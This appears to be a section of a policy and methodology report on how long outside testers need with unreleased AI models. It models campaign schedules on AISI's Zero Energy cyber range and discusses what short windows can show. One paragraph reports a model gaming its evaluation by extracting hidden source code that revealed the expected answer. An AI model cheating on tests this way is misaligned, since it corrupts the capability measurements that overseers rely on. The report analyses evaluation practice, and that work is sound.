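In the softer wording that miclchen quotes from Appendix 3.4, at least 20 business days is "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". A developer could therefore argue that a particular evaluation needs less time, or a tester could argue that a range trial needs more. Under the Code, developers should also give evaluators "appropriate" access to the model and information about it, but Charnock and colleagues find that the Code doesn't specify what "appropriate" means in practice.

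AEF-1, a separate standard for outside evaluations, also says that at least 20 business days are "often necessary" to assess a substantially new system. Testers can use this as a strong argument for more time, but it doesn't oblige developers to provide it.

Of the access periods in the table, only METR's for GPT-5 could have reached the recommended 20 business days. METR received the model 20 weekdays before its release, but may not have kept access throughout. AISI had three working days with Opus 4.6, or 15% of the recommended time. Its eight days of tests on Opus 4.5 included six weekdays, or 30%, if they ran consecutively from 13 November.

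Charnock and colleagues think that testers with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious weaknesses, because they lack the time to design new tests, adapt old ones, build suitable scaffolds or repeat tests that went wrong. This estimate assumes a fixed number of staff, so a larger team could do more in the same time. But extra people wouldn't help much with work that has to happen in order, such as reading one pilot attempt before starting the next.

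In the United States, President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that set up a voluntary framework for government testing. teiss reports that developers may offer the government their most advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The full period contains 20 to 22 weekdays, which roughly matches the European figure.

"Up to 30 days" is a maximum, and a developer could offer three days and stay within it. The framework covers access for the US government, so it provides no time for AISI or for private testers such as METR and Irregular. The period ends when trusted partners receive the model, which may be weeks before the public does. A government tester who keeps access until the public release could therefore have more than 30 days.

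## Do the trials fit into a few days?

Twelve attempts on a hard range fit into four days if the testers can run most of them at the same time. The 96 attempts needed for a margin of 10 percentage points don't fit unless the testers have dozens of copies of the range and a provider that can serve them all at once.

### The schedule

The time a campaign takes, in hours, is

*T* = *P* + ⌈*n* ÷ *k*⌉ × (*R* + *L*) + *C*

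- *T* is the total time from receiving the model to having a checked result.
- *P* is the preparation that needs the model itself, mainly pilot attempts.
- *n* is the number of counted attempts.
- *k* is the number of copies of the range that can run in parallel.
- *R* is the time to reset the copies before each batch.
- *L* is the length of the longest attempt in a batch.
- *C* is the checking still left when the last attempt ends.

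The half-brackets mean that the number of batches is rounded up. Twelve attempts take three batches on either four or five copies, so the fifth copy saves no time. A sixth copy reduces the number of batches to two.

The table uses the two Astra models' median times on Zero Energy for *L* and leaves out preparation, resets and checking.

| Attempts | Copies | Batches | At 15.4 hours each | At 42.6 hours each |
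|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 12 | 185 hours | 511 hours |
| 12 | 4 | 3 | 46 hours | 128 hours |
| 12 | 12 | 1 | 15 hours | 43 hours |
| 24 | 12 | 2 | 31 hours | 85 hours |
| 96 | 12 | 8 | 123 hours | 341 hours |

A four-day window has 96 hours if the agents run day and night. One copy is far too few for either model. Four copies are enough for twelve attempts by GPT-6.2 Astra, but not by the slower GPT-6 Astra. Twelve copies are enough even for 24 attempts by GPT-6 Astra, though only 11 hours remain for everything else. To fit 96 attempts into the window, the testers would need at least 16 copies at GPT-6.2 Astra's median time and 48 at GPT-6 Astra's.

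### Why medians understate a batch

A batch lasts as long as its slowest attempt, and half of all attempts take longer than the median. The chance that no attempt exceeds the median is 1 in 16 for a batch of four and 1 in 4,096 for a batch of twelve.

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attempt took 5.3 hours, about a third of its median. If the slowest took about three times the median, it lasted some 45 hours. Suppose the twelve attempts took 5.3, 8, 10, 12, 13.5, 15, 15.8, 18, 20, 24, 30 and 45 hours. Only the fastest time and the median come from AISI's results. With these times, the schedules become much longer:

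| Copies | Using the median | Using the invented times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 185 hours | 217 hours |
| 4 | 46 hours | 93 hours on average |
| 12 | 15 hours | 45 hours |

With four copies, the total time ranges from 75 hours, when the slowest four attempts share a batch, to 99 hours, when the slowest three are in different batches.

Testers can save time by starting a new attempt whenever a copy becomes free, instead of in fixed batches. On four copies, the same twelve attempts would then take between 54 and 88 hours, depending mostly on when the 45-hour attempt starts. They would need to reset each copy separately, which should be easy if the copies share no servers.

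A complete campaign could still fit into four working days. The testers receive the model at 9 a.m. on Tuesday and start one full-length pilot, which ends shortly after midnight. They spend Wednesday morning reading the important parts and correcting the scaffold, then start twelve attempts at noon. The slowest ends around 9 a.m. on Friday, and four hours of checking finish the work by early afternoon:

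27 + 1 × (0.2 + 45) + 4 ≈ 76 hours

With four copies in fixed batches, the same campaign would take about 125 hours and run into Sunday.

Adding more copies won't make a campaign finish on time if a single attempt takes longer than the time available. If GPT-6 Astra's times varied in the same proportion, its slowest attempt would take about 124 hours, more than five days.

Testers also have to guess *L* before they have seen the model work. Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026) cites a report in The Register that two of the three models finished Zero Energy much faster than AISI's evaluators had expected. An overestimate like that leaves time for more attempts, but if testers guess too low, some attempts will still be unfinished when the window closes.

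Checking may also take longer than four hours. METR (2026) found that its estimate of how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol can complete, called its time horizon, depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in this model than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. If several successes on a range involve similar behavior, the testers need time to decide which ones count before they can report a success rate.

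### Rate limits

The provider's limit on tokens per minute could restrict a campaign before its budget does. Twelve attempts at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price cost about $2,000, which is small compared with the cost of the staff and the range. At the median time and token count that Help Net Security reports, each attempt uses about 79,000 tokens a minute:

| Attempts at once | Tokens per minute |
|---|---|
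| 4 | 320,000 |
| 12 | 950,000 |
| 40 | 3.2 million |
| 96 | 7.6 million |

The limit sets a minimum time that no number of copies can reduce:

minimum time = *n* × tokens per attempt ÷ tokens allowed per minute

Twelve attempts at 73.1 million tokens each use 877 million tokens in total. Under an assumed limit of 500,000 tokens a minute, they would take at least 29 hours, however many copies the testers had. Running them in two batches on six copies would take about 31 hours at the median pace, so using twelve copies would save at most about two hours. To finish 96 attempts within 96 hours, the testers would need a limit of at least 1.2 million tokens a minute throughout.

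Use varies widely around these averages. An agent waiting for a network scan uses almost nothing, while one that issues quick commands late in a long record may use several times the average. A campaign can therefore hit its limit even when its average use is below that limit.

Whether the limit includes cached input matters because cached input appears to make up most of an agent's tokens. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) gives the model's public prices as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At the input price, 73.1 million tokens would cost $585, but the median attempt cost $168. Even if cached text were free, at most 29% of the tokens could have been billed at the full price. A limit that ignored cached text would therefore count at most about 270,000 tokens a minute for the twelve attempts.

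A developer can raise the limit for an outside tester, but it may have little hardware running an unreleased model. The press accounts of Zero Energy don't include AISI's limit. Testers should agree on a limit with the developer before the testing period starts, since it affects how many copies are worth preparing.

### AISI's four days in November

The Zero Energy trial of GPT-6.2 Astra is the best published case of a range campaign completed within a few days. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI tested a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November. Diario TI gives the same dates, but it draws partly on other summaries, so the two accounts may share a source. Constantin's account is the stronger of the two because it refers to AISI's technical report for other details of the trial.

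The dates ran from Tuesday to Friday. AISI completed all twelve attempts, and neither account says how many ran at once.

The published times are enough to show that some of them overlapped. The attempts would have taken the least time if five had matched the fastest time and the other seven had taken exactly the median:

5 × 5.3 + 7 × 15.4 ≈ 134 hours

Four full days have only 96 hours, so if the dates are right, AISI must have run at least two attempts at the same time. The invented times above total 217 hours, which would have required at least three copies.

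The case is therefore consistent with the formula but hardly tests it, because anything from two or three copies to twelve could have produced the result. A proper test would need the number of copies and the start and end times of each attempt. Those figures would also show whether the four days included pilots, or whether AISI had tuned the scaffold on GPT-6 Astra beforehand.

AISI can run larger campaigns than this one. The exercise that led to its July incident covered 122 attempts by seven models on two ranges, one of them new. That averages about nine attempts per model on each range, though the attempts were unevenly divided.

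OpenAI had little time to act on the November results. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated Tuesday 17 November, the day of the release. If AISI passed on its findings on Friday evening, OpenAI had a weekend and one working day. According to Thesis9, OpenAI told The Guardian that it launched the model with tighter safeguards for higher-risk cybersecurity help and extra vetting for users who wanted broader access. It isn't clear whether AISI's results prompted any of these measures or OpenAI had already planned them.

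### Ways to save time

Preparing the range and a scaffold before the model arrives saves the most time. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and then reportedly needed four days to test GPT-6.2 Astra on it. Ghanem explains that AISI also chose automated tests early on, partly to make the best use of its access before release. Automated tests can run overnight and give every model the same instructions. Developers can also help, as OpenAI did when it gave METR a guide for outside testers of GPT-5.6 Sol on setting up its Codex scaffold. The guide should save some of the work of finding out how the model runs best.

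But testers who prepare a range early have to build it for a model they haven't seen. According to Diario TI, AISI expected no public model to complete Zero Energy in 2026, but two did. AISI warned that, at this pace, models could overtake new ranges before it finishes building them, Infobae reports. If a model solves a range every time, testers learn only the minimum it can do. Preparing early also doesn't guarantee a sound range, since AISI's review missed the router fault on Zero Energy.

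**Starting partway along the attack** shortens every attempt. It can also let testers run both halves at once. If breaking in took 20 hours and taking over the inner network took another 25, separate trials of each half would finish in 25 hours instead of 45, using twice as many copies. Suppose the agent succeeded in 8 of 12 attempts at the outer half and 9 of 12 at the inner half. The estimated success rate for the whole attack would be

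8/12 × 9/12 = 50%

This is correct only if agents that break in do as well afterwards as agents that start inside with an empty record. Mathur says AISI plans two starting positions for the next version of Zero Energy. These should help testers see where an attack fails, but testers still need some attempts that run from beginning to end to measure the whole attack.

**Running fewer attempts at the full budget** saves less time the more copies the testers have. On one copy, six attempts take half as long as twelve. With a copy for every attempt, a campaign lasts as long as its slowest attempt. With the invented times, that would average 36 hours for six attempts and 45 for twelve. Running only six would also make the result less certain. If all six succeeded, the lower limit of the exact 95% interval would be 54%, compared with 74% if all twelve did.

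**A fixed time limit** shortens a batch by removing its slowest attempts. With the invented times and twelve copies, it would have these effects:

| Limit per attempt | Successes | Length of the batch |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 7 of 12 | 16 hours |
| 24 hours | 10 of 12 | 24 hours |
| None | 12 of 12 | 45 hours |

A 24-hour limit nearly halves the time the batch takes and turns two successes into failures. The result is still accurate if the testers report it as "10 of 12 within 24 hours". It misleads only readers who take it as the model's success rate with unlimited time.

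Testers could instead stop an attempt after, say, ten hours without a new step, which would let a slow agent continue as long as it is still advancing. They need a list of steps to apply that rule, and Zero Energy has no planned route to base one on. An agent there might spend ten hours on an experiment that later gives it access to the whole network. A tester reading the transcript might recognise that, but if a person makes the decision during the trial, their expectations about the model can more easily influence the result.

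**Extrapolation** would let evaluators skip long attempts if it worked. AISI suggests that evaluators may need ways to estimate long-run performance from shorter, cheaper runs, for example by extending the curve of success against tokens. Without them, it expects the gap between measured and actual ability to widen as models improve.

Zero Energy shows how badly this can fail for a complete intrusion. After five hours, none of GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve attempts had succeeded. A curve fitted to those results would have been flat at zero, but all twelve attempts eventually succeeded.

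Completed steps are easier to extrapolate because they start to accumulate early, but small errors still grow. Suppose testers measure the average number of completed steps at 2.5 and 10 million tokens and extend the line to 100 million. The measurements are two doublings apart, and the target is another 3.3 doublings away. If the average at 10 million is two steps too high by chance, the forecast will be about 5.3 steps too high, which is nearly as much as Opus 4.6 improved on The Last Ones between 10 and 100 million tokens. The line also can't show whether the agent will get stuck at a step it hasn't reached. Extrapolation could help testers decide which attempts deserve a longer budget, but it is poor evidence that a model can't complete an attack.

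**Using an earlier checkpoint** can add weeks to the testing window. A success is useful evidence, since the final version will probably be at least as capable unless later training has weakened the skill. A failure is much less reassuring, because a later version may still succeed, as Mythos Preview did on Cooling Tower after an earlier version had never solved it. Developers can sometimes avoid the problem by providing the final checkpoint before release, as OpenAI did when it gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol. METR also received a version it calls "railfree", presumably one without some of the usual safeguards.

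**Finishing after the release** removes the deadline, but the additional attempts can't affect the release decision. GPT-6.2 Astra's release had no trial period afterwards. Rojas reports that the model became available in ChatGPT Work, Codex and the developer interface on the same day. AISI published its results two weeks later. Later attempts are most useful for refining the estimate of a success rate that is already roughly known. The testers should decide beforehand how many to run.

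Of these methods, preparing early and running more copies lose the least evidence, so testers with a short window should use them first. If that isn't enough, setting a time limit and reporting it with the result is safer than extrapolating, because readers can see exactly what the testers measured.

### What each window can support

The table assumes twelve copies, one full-length pilot, fixed batches, four hours of checking and an agent that always succeeds given enough time. It uses the invented times for the faster model and lengthens them proportionally for the slower one. Three working days run from 9 a.m. on the first day to 5 p.m. on the third, a total of 56 hours. Four weeks end at 5 p.m. on the fourth Friday.

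| Window | Finished attempts, 15.4-hour median | Finished attempts, 42.6-hour median |
|---|---|---|
| Three working days | 10 of 12 | None |
| Four days (96 hours) | 12 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Seven days | 36 of 36 | 11 of 12 |
| Four weeks | 144 of 144 | 48 of 48 |

The pilot takes nearly all of the slower model's three days. If the testers skipped it, 8 of the 12 attempts would finish, but a single wrong setting could invalidate every attempt. They could also run the pilot alongside other attempts and count those only if the pilot revealed no fault. They would need to write down beforehand what counts as a fault.

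Even three working days may be enough to show that a model can succeed. When twelve attempts start together, the wait for the first success depends on the fastest successful attempt rather than the median one. For GPT-6.2 Astra, that wait would have been a little over five hours. A successful pilot also shows that the model can succeed, although it can't count towards the success rate.

This is close to one of OpenAI's criteria for its Critical rating for cybersecurity risk. As Thesis9 describes it, the criterion is whether a model can devise and carry out a new end-to-end attack on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal. One confirmed success on a suitable range is direct evidence that it can, so a tester doesn't need a precise success rate to support the rating.

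A failure in a short trial doesn't show that the model is unable to complete the attack. In the table, the slower model finishes nothing in three days, although it always succeeds given enough time. After such a failure, testers can report how far the agent got and which limit stopped it.

Twelve attempts in four days give a margin of error of about 28 percentage points for a success rate near 50%. That is enough to distinguish an agent that nearly always succeeds from one that rarely does, but not much more. The faster model can make 36 attempts in seven days, which reduces the margin to 16 points. Reducing it to 10 points would take that model 96 attempts, or about 16 days on twelve copies. About eight days of a four-week window would then remain, which could be used for several more pilots.

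If every attempt had its own copy of the range, the 96 attempts would take 76 hours, the same as twelve attempts. For a range the size of The Last Ones, this would require more than 1,900 hosts, and the agents would together use 7.6 million tokens a minute.

**Is it better than an older model?** Only the new model's attempts have to fit into the window, because testers can run the older model at any time if they still have access to it. Four days are enough to show a very large difference, such as twelve successes against a model that always fails. Distinguishing a 30% success rate from a 60% one takes about 40 attempts per model, or about nine days on twelve copies. With 40 copies, the new model's attempts would fit into four days.

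The older results are useful only if the range stays the same. AISI expects to test other developers' models. If it uses the corrected version of Zero Energy, those models will start from a harder position than the Astra models did. A fair comparison would then require new attempts with the Astra models, ideally before the next access window opens.
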